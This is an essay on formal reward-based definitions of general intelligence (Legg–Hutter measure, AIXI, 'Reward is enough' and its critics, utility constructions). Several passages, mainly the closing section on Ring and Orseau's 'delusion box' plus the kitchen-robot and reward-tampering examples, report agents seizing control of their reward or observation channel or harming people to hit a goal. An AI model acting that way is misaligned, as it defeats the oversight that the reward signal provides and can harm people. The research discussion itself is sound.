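# Reward in formal definitions of general intelligence: whether it is too narrow, whether utility can replace it, and whether one number is enough

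## Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and its use of reward

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence with an equation, whereas nearly all of the dozens of other definitions by psychologists and AI researchers are in words. Their universal intelligence measure scores any agent, meaning any system that chooses actions, such as a fly or a chess computer. The score is the total reward the agent can expect to collect, summed over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Reward here is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the sum of these numbers.

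*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents the measure as the formal, quantitative definition of machine intelligence. People have objected to its reliance on reward since at least 2011, and their objections are easier to judge after seeing how reward and the other terms fit into the equation.

Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence, about 70 according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and summarized them as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then built their equation by finding a mathematical object for each part of that definition.

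### The Two Coins Game

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a perception. Each perception consists of an observation, which carries information, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, the possible perceptions are (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3). The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far.

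A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. The measure doesn't depend on what happens inside the agent, so mathematically the agent is just its policy, written π, whether it is a program or a human pressing keys on a keyboard. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule that gives the probability of each next perception for every history.

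Legg and Hutter illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing if it is wrong. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is $1 or $0.

With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, no heads a quarter of the time and two heads a quarter of the time. Guessing 1 therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, and guessing 0 or 2 earns 25 cents. The best policy is to always guess 1 and ignore the history. If the coins might be biased, the history matters, and a good agent would keep a count of heads and switch to 0 or 2 if the count suggested that guess would earn more.

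### Adding up the rewards in one environment

"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous because agents can collect their rewards at different times, so which agent did better can depend on when one stops counting. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. After 100 cycles it has about 90. Another agent spends its first 80 cycles exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per cycle, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles it has 36. If both continue, the explorer catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that.

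The usual remedy is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. It multiplies a reward i steps ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), or about 20 steps in this case. Legg and Hutter found discounting unsatisfactory for a universal measure because, for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess. Each γ would also give a different definition of intelligence, and they wanted only one.

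So Legg and Hutter dropped the discount and instead required that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. Any preference for early over late reward is then built into the rewards themselves. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is the expected sum of all the rewards that π receives from μ, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

The Two Coins Game as described breaks this condition, since a lucky player could win a dollar every round forever. The game meets the condition if the prize is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and 2^(−k) in round k, because the prizes then add up to 1. With these prizes, always guessing 1 has V = 1/2, and always guessing 0 has V = 1/4.

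Patience can still benefit an agent when rewards shrink over time. In another of Legg and Hutter's small environments, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. In cycle k it can rest there for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or it can climb for a reward of 0 and slide down in the next cycle for a reward of 2^(−(k+1)). Over the two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs on purpose, because resting always gives more in the current cycle.

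### From one environment to all of them

Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" consists of every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward stays within the limit. These environments can still behave randomly. For example, a fair coin is unpredictable, but a very short program can calculate its odds. Including non-computable environments would add some that have no finite description and that nobody could use in a test.

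There are infinitely many computable environments, so an average cannot weight them all equally. Legg and Hutter choose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, a sensible person answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

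Following Occam's razor does not guarantee success. In one of Legg and Hutter's stories, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and offers them one at a time. The player gets the note if he says "Yes" and loses it if he says "No". A bright player soon says "Yes" every time, but in round 13 the questioner responds by shooting him. A dim player who never spotted the pattern might have said "No" and lived. The bright player still chose more intelligently, given what he knew. The measure should therefore favour agents that apply Occam's razor well on average, which it can do by giving simple environments more weight.

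Simplicity needs a number too. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string has high complexity, because the shortest program for it has to contain more or less the whole string. Applied to environments, K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, which makes the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Putting the parts together gives the universal intelligence of an agent:

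Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that meet the conditions above. Reward appears in the formula only inside V, which is also the only term that measures how well an agent achieves goals.

### A small calculation

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, since K is uncomputable, but a toy version with made-up complexities shows how the parts work together. Suppose only three environments exist, all variants of the Two Coins Game with the shrinking prizes. In the first, the coins have heads on both sides, so two heads come up every time. In the second, the coins are fair. In the third, the number of heads repeats the cycle 1, 0, 1, 2.

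Two agents play. One always guesses 1. The other guesses 1 in the first round and after that repeats whatever number came up last.

| Environment | K (made up) | Weight | V, always guesses 1 | V, repeats last result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coins | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fair coins | 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| Cycle 1, 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 1/64 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Weighted total (Υ)** | | | **0.073** | **0.188** |

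With two-headed coins, the repeating agent misses the first prize and wins all the others, which add up to 1/2. With fair coins, it has an even chance at the first prize, worth 1/4 on average. After that it wins whenever two tosses in a row give the same count, which happens with probability 3/8. That adds 3/8 of the remaining 1/2, or 3/16, for a total of 7/16. In the cycle, it wins only the first round, because no number follows itself. The agent that always guesses 1 wins every odd-numbered round of the cycle, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3.

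The repeating agent does worse in two of the three environments but still gets more than twice the overall score, because it can learn, if crudely, and learning happens to help in the simplest environment. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to argue that Deep Blue, an IBM machine that only played chess, would score very low. Its V in the chess environment is high, but that environment has little weight, and a simple program that keeps statistics on which actions earn reward would score higher.

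The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in the theory on the choice of "reference machine", and this choice can change how agents rank. In the example, if another machine needed six bits for the two-headed coins instead of two, the repeating agent's total would drop to 0.070 and the two agents would swap ranks. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem and concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove it, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below 100. Both problems are serious, but they come from the weights, so a version of Υ that scored success by something other than reward would have them too.

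### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter defined some years before the measure existed. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be its environment and that agrees with the history so far, and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. For each available action, it calculates the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, assuming it chooses as well as possible at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total. It learns by eliminating programs that contradict the growing history. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line and calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". AIXI is only limit-computable: a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but it cannot in general tell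 when the guesses have settled. A simplified approximation learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, keeping AIXI's reward signal. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures the right thing.

### Why the goal arrives as a reward

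Legg and Hutter's case for including a reward starts from the need for a goal. They allow that an agent without one might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but argue that its intelligence would be impossible to observe and would have no practical consequence. This argument is about what can be measured, so a reader could accept it and still hold that unobserved intelligence is intelligence. But it is a reasonable starting point for a definition that is supposed to lead to tests.

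If an agent must have a goal, it needs some way of knowing what the goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one goal, and measuring general ability requires giving the same agent many different tasks. A designer could instead explain the goal in language, as people do with each other. But this doesn't work with a dog or a cat, and a scale that covers very simple agents cannot require them to understand instructions.

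Animal trainers and experimenters reward the behaviour they want with food, and the animal works out the task from what earns a treat. Legg and Hutter borrow this method by adding a reward channel to their model. The channel has, in their words, "the simplest possible semantics", because it conveys only how well things stand for the agent at that moment. Every agent then has the same fixed goal in a narrow sense, which is to get as much reward as possible. But the model doesn't restrict what triggers the reward, so in a broader sense the goal can be almost anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

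Legg and Hutter mention a drawback of this method that researchers on animal intelligence know well. An animal that does poorly may have been unable to solve the task, or it may never have found out what the task was. By design, the universal measure does not separate these two kinds of failure. An agent that is slow to infer aims from rewards will get a low score, even if it could solve the problem at once if told the aim.

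In the Two Coins Game, changing only the reward changes the player's goal. If the player won a dollar for each wrong guess instead of each correct one, the coins would fall as before and the observations would be the same. The best policy, however, would be to guess 0 or 2, since either guess is wrong three times out of four. The formula for Υ has no separate symbol for a goal because specifying the environment, including its rewards, also specifies the goal.

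When Hutter first presented AIXI, in 2000, he also meant the reward channel as a means of control. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* splits the agent's input into a regular part and a "credit", the earlier name for the reward. Hutter explains the split by saying that humans will eventually be the environment with which the system communicates, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He also calls the sum of future credits the agent's "utility", which can confuse readers because most later writers use that word for something that need not reach the agent as a signal.

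Each perception consists of an observation and a reward, and both enter the agent's history in the same way. A policy can therefore use past rewards as evidence about the world, just as it uses past observations, and AIXI predicts the two together. Rewards differ from observations in their role in the formula for V, which adds up rewards but not observations.

### The exchange of 2011

In 2011 two writers on machine intelligence circulated parts of a draft online for comment. They endorsed the informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but in a footnote they declined to endorse Legg's formal version. A reader who thought well of the formal version asked what was wrong with it. The reply was that it covers only reinforcement-learning agents, which learn to maximise a reward signal.

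Another commenter did not see this as a major obstacle, because anyone who dislikes "reward" can replace it with "utility". He also considered reinforcement learning a fairly general framework, except that it requires the reward to be a single number. Researchers in the field usually reply that if an agent seems to need several reward signals, it can keep a single reward and receive the remaining signals as observations through its sensory channels, which is "mathematically equivalent". The commenter called this reply "kinda true".

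The brief exchange left three questions open. One is whether a definition built on reward leaves out agents that ought to count as intelligent, as the objection claims. Legg and Hutter give this objection some support when they remark that a more accurate model would have a goal system separate from the environment.

Another question is whether utility can replace reward. A utility function here scores whole histories or states of the world, and the agent doesn't have to be given the score. Theorists have since built versions of AIXI that use utility functions, including the one in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It is debatable whether such an agent is a different kind of agent from the original or differs only in name.

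The word "equivalent" is still in question. Suppose the Two Coins Game sent the player a second reward in each round, a score for how quickly the player guessed. Moving that score into the observation loses no information, because it stays in the history, which every policy can use. But V adds up only the rewards, which no longer include the score, so an agent that maximises V will guess quickly only if speed also earns dollars.

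## Conceptual arguments over whether a reward-based definition is too narrow

The 2011 objection was that Legg's formal definition covers only agents that learn to maximise a reward signal. People who call the definition too narrow for this reason can mean at least three things. Some mean that it leaves out agents that pursue goals without receiving any reward. Others object that it places reward outside the agent, whereas animals compute pleasure and pain inside their own bodies. Still others think achieving goals is only one aspect of intelligence, however the goals are conveyed. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

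### Agents that pursue goals without a reward

Υ does give such agents a score, because it applies to any policy, including one that ignores its rewards. But such an agent can score high only by luck. Suppose a shrewd player of the Two Coins Game cares only about guessing wrong. In the toy calculation with three environments, he can predict the coins well enough never to win with the two-headed coins or in the repeating cycle. With fair coins he guesses 0 or 2, which still wins him a quarter of the prize money on average. His total is 1/8 × 1/4, or about 0.031, which is less than the 0.073 scored by a player who guesses 1 every time and learns nothing.

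Defenders of the measure can reply that every test works this way. A person who deliberately gives wrong answers on an IQ test gets a low score, and nobody redefines intelligence to prevent this. The reply is weaker for an agent that can take up many different goals but learns of them from something other than reward, such as spoken instructions. If an environment includes instructions and rewards obedience, an obedient agent will collect the reward without caring about it. But simple environments carry most of the weight in Υ, and few of them will contain instructions in a language the agent knows. The complaint that the measure is too narrow is therefore correct for agents of this kind, since they would get low scores mainly because nobody told them what to do.

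### Legg and Hutter's separate goal system

Legg and Hutter concede that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. In humans, the interpretation happens internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. They were answering critics who found it unrealistic to require that an environment's total reward never exceed 1, since a game can respect such a limit but it seems odd to demand it of the universe.

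Legg and Hutter reject the alternative of moving reward into the agent, because a perfect agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. A more accurate framework, they write, would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the environment and reward the agent accordingly. The limit on total reward would then apply to the goal system rather than to the universe. For their own purposes, however, they thought it enough to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

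The goal system is easy to fold into the environment. One program describes the world, taking in actions and producing observations. Another describes the goal system, reading the state of the world and producing a number. Running both at each step gives a single program that outputs an observation and a reward, which is what Legg and Hutter call an "environment". The agent receives the same inputs as before, so V does not change.

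The weights are more of a problem, because they make elaborate goals hardly count. If neither the world's program nor the goal's program helps to shorten the other, the combined program is about as long as the two together. A 10-bit world with a 5-bit goal then gets a weight of about 2^(−15), while the same world with a 20-bit goal gets about 2^(−30), which is roughly 33,000 times smaller.

Folding answers most of the complaint about animals, because the boundary between agent and environment doesn't have to be the animal's skin. If "the agent" means only the part of a squirrel that makes decisions, then its stomach and the nerves that register hunger belong to the environment. But the drug problem remains. Once the goal system is part of the environment, some environments will let the agent tamper with that system and set its own reward to the maximum, which is as much a success under the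 formula as reward obtained any other way.

Neither version helps with agents that work without reward, because even the three-part framework has a goal system that rewards the agent.

### Whether achieving goals is all there is to intelligence

Legg and Hutter discuss a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a general capability involving, among other things, reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. They see no conflict with their own definition, because they take intelligence to be the effect of capacities like these. An agent that lacked one of them would do worse in many environments, and another agent might do just as well using capacities that humans don't have.

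Legg and Hutter treat understanding, creativity and consciousness as relevant only so far as they change measurable performance. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that if an agent succeeds across a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or such a table. Their position is consistent, but anyone who thinks intelligence is more than performance will say that it assumes what is in dispute.

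Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has worked on definitions like Legg and Hutter's, questions whether prediction and reward are as relevant to minds far beyond the human level. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), he accepts that both are closely connected with intelligence in everyday human and animal life. But far more advanced minds might not experience time as a linear flow, in which case prediction could matter less to them. He mentions the intelligent ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, and suggests that a fixation on maximising reward may belong to "early-stage minds living in a primitive condition of material scarcity". He also reports Matt Mahoney's comment that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed the human brain in knowledge and computing power, but that none of them, except perhaps evolution, could be modelled as a reward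 learner.

Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and they don't all count against the measure. Υ depends on how much reward a system would collect, even if a reward learner isn't the best model of that system, and humanity, suitably organised, could play the Two Coins Game as well as anyone. With evolution or the internet, it is hard to say what the actions and observations would be, so the measure gives no clear answer. Lem's ocean is a stronger case against the measure. If it ignored every reward it was offered, it might score no higher than an agent that does nothing, and a critic can fairly find that absurd.

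### Goertzel's alternative

Nine years later, Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, went further and argued that intelligence is open-ended and that no number, or even list of numbers, captures it as a whole. He holds that a system can still be measured in particular respects, including joy, growth, choice and skill at achieving goals. He describes joy in terms of patterns that persist over time, and growth in terms of new patterns. These measures depend on his own theory of what a pattern is, and he admits that nobody understands well how the measures relate to each other.

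For the skill of achieving goals he offers an alternative to Υ, which he calls pragmatic general intelligence. It gives goals a place of their own in the formula:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T)

The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and stretches of time T. A goal is a function that turns a history into a reward. The weight ν(μ) sets how much an environment counts, and γ(g, μ) sets how much a goal counts in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if T is a sensible length of time for judging that goal and 0 otherwise. V is the agent's expected reward over that time. The agent also receives the goal itself as an input, alongside its observations and rewards.

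A single round of the Two Coins Game with fair coins shows the difference. Suppose the agent's goal is either to guess right or to guess wrong, with a reward of 1 for success. An agent that always guesses 1 succeeds half the time at either goal. An agent that reads its goal can guess 1 when it should be right, succeeding half the time, and 0 when it should be wrong, succeeding three quarters of the time. If the goals have equal weight, the first agent scores 0.5 and the second 0.625. If guessing right has nine tenths of the weight, the first still scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.525. Under Υ the two goals would be two environments, and the agent would have to find out from its rewards which one it was in.

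Goertzel's measure thus comes close to the three-part framework that Legg and Hutter described but did not use. It also reduces an old problem with animal tests, in which a poor result may only mean that the animal never discovered the task. But the agent must be able to use a stated goal, an ability that Legg and Hutter did not want to assume in a dog or a cat. Each choice of ν and γ also defines a different measure, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a single one.

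The measure still depends on reward. The goal function sets the reward at each step and V adds the rewards up, so it accommodates agents that are indifferent to reward no better than Υ does. Elsewhere in the same work, Goertzel considers goal functions that only assign numbers to future histories and need not take the form of expected rewards. He also proposes a version of the measure that divides the score by the computing effort the agent spends, so that if two agents get the same results, the more efficient one scores higher.

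### "Reward is enough"

In defence of reward, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind proposed in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can be seen as a means of getting as much reward as possible. These abilities include perception, language, social intelligence and generalisation, which researchers have usually studied as separate problems, each with its own objective.

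Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger down, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff about their location so that other animals don't steal them. This one reward therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, predict mess from conversation, and encourage small children to make less of it. They think this explains why an ability exists as well as what it does. For example, an animal tells crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten.

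This argument depends much more on the richness of the environment than on the choice of reward. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do very well, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting corporation. Their main evidence from existing systems is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose only reward was +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing. Earlier work on the board game Go had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and researchers had struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together, and the same method learned chess. AlphaZero is a good example of one reward leading to many skills, although Silver and colleagues acknowledge that game environments are far narrower than those that animals face.

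"Reward is Enough" defines a reward as "a special scalar observation", meaning a single number, that measures progress towards a goal at each moment. The reward comes from the environment, which in this paper includes the agent's body. As in Legg and Hutter's model, a reward differs from the agent's other observations only because the agent's objective is defined in terms of it.

Readers easily confuse the hypothesis in "Reward is enough" with the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors. The reward hypothesis holds that a single reward can represent any goal, and theorists have since worked out the assumptions about preferences that it needs. "Reward is enough" is about the abilities that arise when an agent pursues some reward. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Hunger might be enough to make a squirrel clever even if some human ambition could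 not be expressed as a reward, and every goal might be expressible as a reward even if agents that pursued rewards never became very intelligent.

If "Reward is enough" is right, it helps answer the objection that Legg and Hutter's definition covers only one aspect of intelligence, achieving goals, because the other aspects would tend to come with it. It helps much less with the objection that some agents receive no reward, because reward could be enough for intelligence without being necessary. Silver and colleagues do suggest that all intelligence can be *understood* as serving reward, but this is a loose requirement. They allow that the squirrel's reward could equally be survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success, so the squirrel's behaviour can't show that any one of these is correct.

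Silver and colleagues also differ from Legg and Hutter about what makes intelligence general. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, a general agent does well across many environments with different rewards. Silver and colleagues argue that one reward in one sufficiently rich environment can be enough, because a long life in such an environment presents a vast variety of smaller goals.

### The case for several rewards

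Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues replied within the year in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They object to making the reward a single number, not to maximising reward itself. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and reproduction, and a self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. Vamplew and colleagues would keep such quantities separate in a vector reward, which consists of several numbers delivered at each step.

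They agree with Silver and colleagues that a single reward can account for knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic development of language. They doubt that it can account for subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone now without losing their trust later. On social intelligence, they point out that a game in which each player has one payoff always has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, but a game in which each player has several payoffs may have none. This shows that the two kinds of game really differ, but not that an agent needs several rewards to be socially intelligent, since people get by in many situations that have no equilibrium.

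Their argument about changing goals is more convincing. Suppose a kitchen robot receives a reward of 3 for cleanliness and 2 for safety, and its owner at first counts them equally. A robot that receives only the total of 5 can't tell how much came from each, so it has to learn its job again if the owner later decides that safety should count double. A robot that has kept track of both numbers can work out at once that the same behaviour is now worth 7.

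The best reply, which researchers proposed in 2011, is to give the robot the total as its reward and show it the 3 and the 2 as observations. Vamplew and colleagues direct their argument at agents that observe "only a scalar reward", but agents in Legg and Hutter's model always receive observations too. The reply works if the robot has reason to expect the change, because learning about the parts then helps it get reward later. Otherwise, nothing in its objective gives it a reason to attend to them. The reply also assumes that some total expresses what the owner wants. Vamplew and colleagues deny that this is always true, because weighted sums miss some trade-offs and a single number cannot represent some rankings.

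They anticipate another reply, that an agent with one reward might develop several internal rewards for itself. They think something like this has already happened in evolution, which selects for reproduction alone but produced animals with many separate drives, and they cite a good deal of biological evidence for these drives. They answer that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to do the same, and that designers would find it more practical to build in several rewards from the start. That may well be good engineering advice, but it gives up much of the claim in their title, because it leaves open the possibility that one number is enough in principle.

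Much of the rest of their article is about safety. They point out that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that consumes all available resources and enslaves humanity to make paperclips. This danger is a serious reason not to build such an agent, but it does not show that the agent is unintelligent, since the agent is frightening only because it is so capable.

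### The kitchen robot that removes the source of the mess

*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that rewarding a robot for cleanliness need not give it the abilities Silver and colleagues list. The robot might instead destroy everything that makes a mess, "utensils, pets, children, along with their parents", and keep the kitchen clean permanently. To prevent this, the designer has to tell the robot what it must not do.

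Glukhov admits that one could try to save the hypothesis by writing the prohibitions into the reward or the environment, much as Legg and Hutter do with the goal system. But an intelligent person would then have to supply the prohibitions, and check them again whenever a new kind of pet or a toddler joins the family. So some of the intelligence that seemed to come from the reward would actually come from the person who designed it.

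A defender can answer that a robot able to overpower a household would need a good deal of perception and planning, so the story shows a badly chosen goal and not a lack of intelligence. That is correct, but Glukhov has still found a real gap. A reward makes an ability necessary only if there is no easier way to get the reward, and a robot that can remove the children doesn't need the social skill to win them over. Whether a rich environment blocks enough of these shortcuts depends on the environment, and Silver and colleagues offer examples and a conjecture on this point but no proof.

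The gap matters less for Legg and Hutter's universal measure. They use reward to set tasks and don't claim that it produces intelligence, so it isn't a problem if the person setting the tasks has to be intelligent.

Glukhov also argues from human behaviour. People continue to innovate and commit crimes, even though the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain and the typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime by honest work. Defenders can say that reward includes more than money, such as a sense of calling. Glukhov replies that once reward includes everything that might motivate a person, nobody can say what that person is maximising or how they would know. He makes a similar charge of overreach when he compares the hypothesis to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus and reinforcement. He thinks beliefs, desires and intentions may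 describe intelligent agents better than states, actions and rewards.

This is a strong objection to explaining what people do by reward. It does not apply to Υ, because an entrepreneur with mixed motives can still play for coins.

Recent results weaken one of his arguments. He held that an agent trained on a single reward could improve existing methods but could not invent anything like block codes, the efficient error-correcting codes used in data storage, because "inventions are human creations". *From AGI to ASI* reports that by 2026 AI systems had found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, so humans are clearly not the only inventors. These results don't show that reward alone was enough, however, because developers train such systems to predict large amounts of human text before training them on rewards.

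### How Legg and Hutter's measure is used in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* is a Google DeepMind paper by fourteen authors, including Legg and Hutter. It uses Υ, which it calls the Legg-Hutter score, as a scale for machines between the human level and the theoretical limit. Human-level AI roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. AIXI is at the top of the scale.

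They say that this use of the score is "not literal". Nobody calculates it, and they state the thresholds in terms of human performance, without mentioning reward. The score illustrates that intelligence lies on a continuum and shows what happens as the range of tasks widens. They allow that a reader who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current or future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Strictly restricting the set would invalidate many of the results showing that AIXI is optimal. Giving tasks of human interest more weight resembles Goertzel's adjustable weights.

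*From AGI to ASI* keeps reward as part of the environment, as the original 2007 definition did. It describes an environment as a combination of dynamics, meaning how the world changes and what the agent perceives of it, and a reward function, which assigns one number to each change of state and action. The score covers all computable environments "with all computable reward functions". This wording separates the goal from the world more clearly than the 2007 definition did, but the agent still receives a single number.

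The theory's acknowledged shortcomings include that AIXI is uncomputable, that it cannot represent itself as part of the world it is reasoning about, and that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. Reliance on reward is not listed among them.

The paper does list a related difficulty, the evaluation problem, among the practical obstacles to superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how to produce feedback on general abilities that remains reliable above the human level and grows as fast as the systems do. Without such feedback, according to the paper, AI systems that improve themselves might stall or get worse. In practice, somebody has to supply the reward function that the theory attaches to every environment, as Glukhov said of the kitchen robot.

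## Constructions that replace reward with a utility function

In the 2011 exchange, one commenter thought that anyone who disliked "reward" could simply replace it with "utility". Expressing reward as utility is trivial. An agent's return, the sum of its rewards, depends only on the history, so it is already a utility function on histories, and every agent that maximises reward also maximises a utility. Expressing utility as reward takes more work, because a utility function scores a whole history, and that score has to be turned into rewards along the way.

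### Paying out a utility as reward

The simplest method pays the agent, at each step, whatever the step added to its utility:

r = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step)

Suppose an agent collects apples for three rounds, and its utility is the number of apples it has. It starts with 0, has 2 after the first round and 5 after the second, then loses one in the third and ends with 4. If each reward is the change in utility over a round, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to 4. The total always equals the final utility minus the starting utility, because each utility in between is added once and subtracted once. The starting utility is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by expected total reward gives the same order as ranking them by expected final utility.

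Legg and Hutter allow only rewards between 0 and 1, so their agent cannot receive a negative reward for the ruined apple. Adding 1 to every reward would make that reward non-negative, but over an endless history the added rewards would grow without limit, and Legg and Hutter cap the total at 1.

A different reward rule avoids the problem by rewarding each rise in the lowest utility the agent could still end up with. Suppose the agent can keep apples safe by locking them in a cupboard, but could lose all the others. It has locked away 1 apple after the first round and a total of 3 after the second. The game ends after the third round, and the agent keeps all 4 of its apples.

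| | Apples | Reward by differences | Fewest apples it could still end with | Reward for a rise in that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | | 0 | |
| Round 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Round 3 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | | **4** |

Each step only rules out possible futures, so the lowest attainable utility can never fall and none of the rewards is negative. If the agent can never have more than ten apples, dividing every utility by ten also keeps the total reward within the cap.

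If the utility function u is continuous, the rewards over an infinite history add up to the history's utility minus the lowest utility attainable at the start. Continuity means that histories get closer in utility as they share a longer beginning, so the lowest attainable utility rises towards the history's utility. A goal such as "never press the red button", worth 1 if the agent never presses it and 0 otherwise, is not continuous. The agent could always press the button at the next step, so the lowest attainable utility stays at 0 and the agent never receives any reward.

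This argument is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem. Hibbard's (2008) *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* describes Legg and Hutter's framework as drawing rewards from a finite set of rational numbers. A continuous utility may require infinitely many different payments, so a finite set can only approximate it. If the allowed rewards are the multiples of 1/1000, the payer can hold back each payment until the lowest attainable utility passes the next multiple. The best policy under these rounded payments loses at most 1/1000 in expected utility.

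Both reward rules also rely on Legg and Hutter's decision not to discount future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the rewards of 2, 3 and −1 would count as 2, 2.4 and −0.64, a total of 3.76. Five apples that all arrived in the last round would count as only 3.2, so the agent would rather end with four apples than with five.

The totals agree for every policy in every environment, but an agent with the utility function in its program can still behave differently from one that learns from rewards. The first can pursue apples from the start, while AIXI has to learn from its rewards that apples matter and may waste the first round collecting pears. The second payment rule makes this harder to learn, because the reward comes when an apple is safe rather than when the agent picks it. The rewards can also depend on anything earlier in the history. Legg and Hutter's environments permit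 this, although much of reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends only on the latest step.

### Agents that take control of the signal

The reward rules also depend on the agent receiving exactly the reward the formula prescribes. In a physical environment, some device has to count the apples and send the reward, and a capable agent may find it easier to alter the device than to collect apples.

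Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) models this with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a small program, which the box applies to the next observation before passing it on. At first the box leaves observations unchanged.

A reward-maximising agent will program the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), since the agent could earn at most 1 per step if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. An agent that expects 0.6 per step without using the box switches to it by the time it is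 about 71% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches by about 91%.

Replacing reward with utility does not solve this by itself. Ring and Orseau's second agent has no reward signal, only a goal, which it counts as achieved when its observations match a certain pattern. It uses the box to show itself that pattern. A third agent gets its utility from predicting its observations correctly, and uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict. In one respect these two agents do worse than the reward maximiser, which can keep observing the world because it needs to overwrite only its reward. They overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

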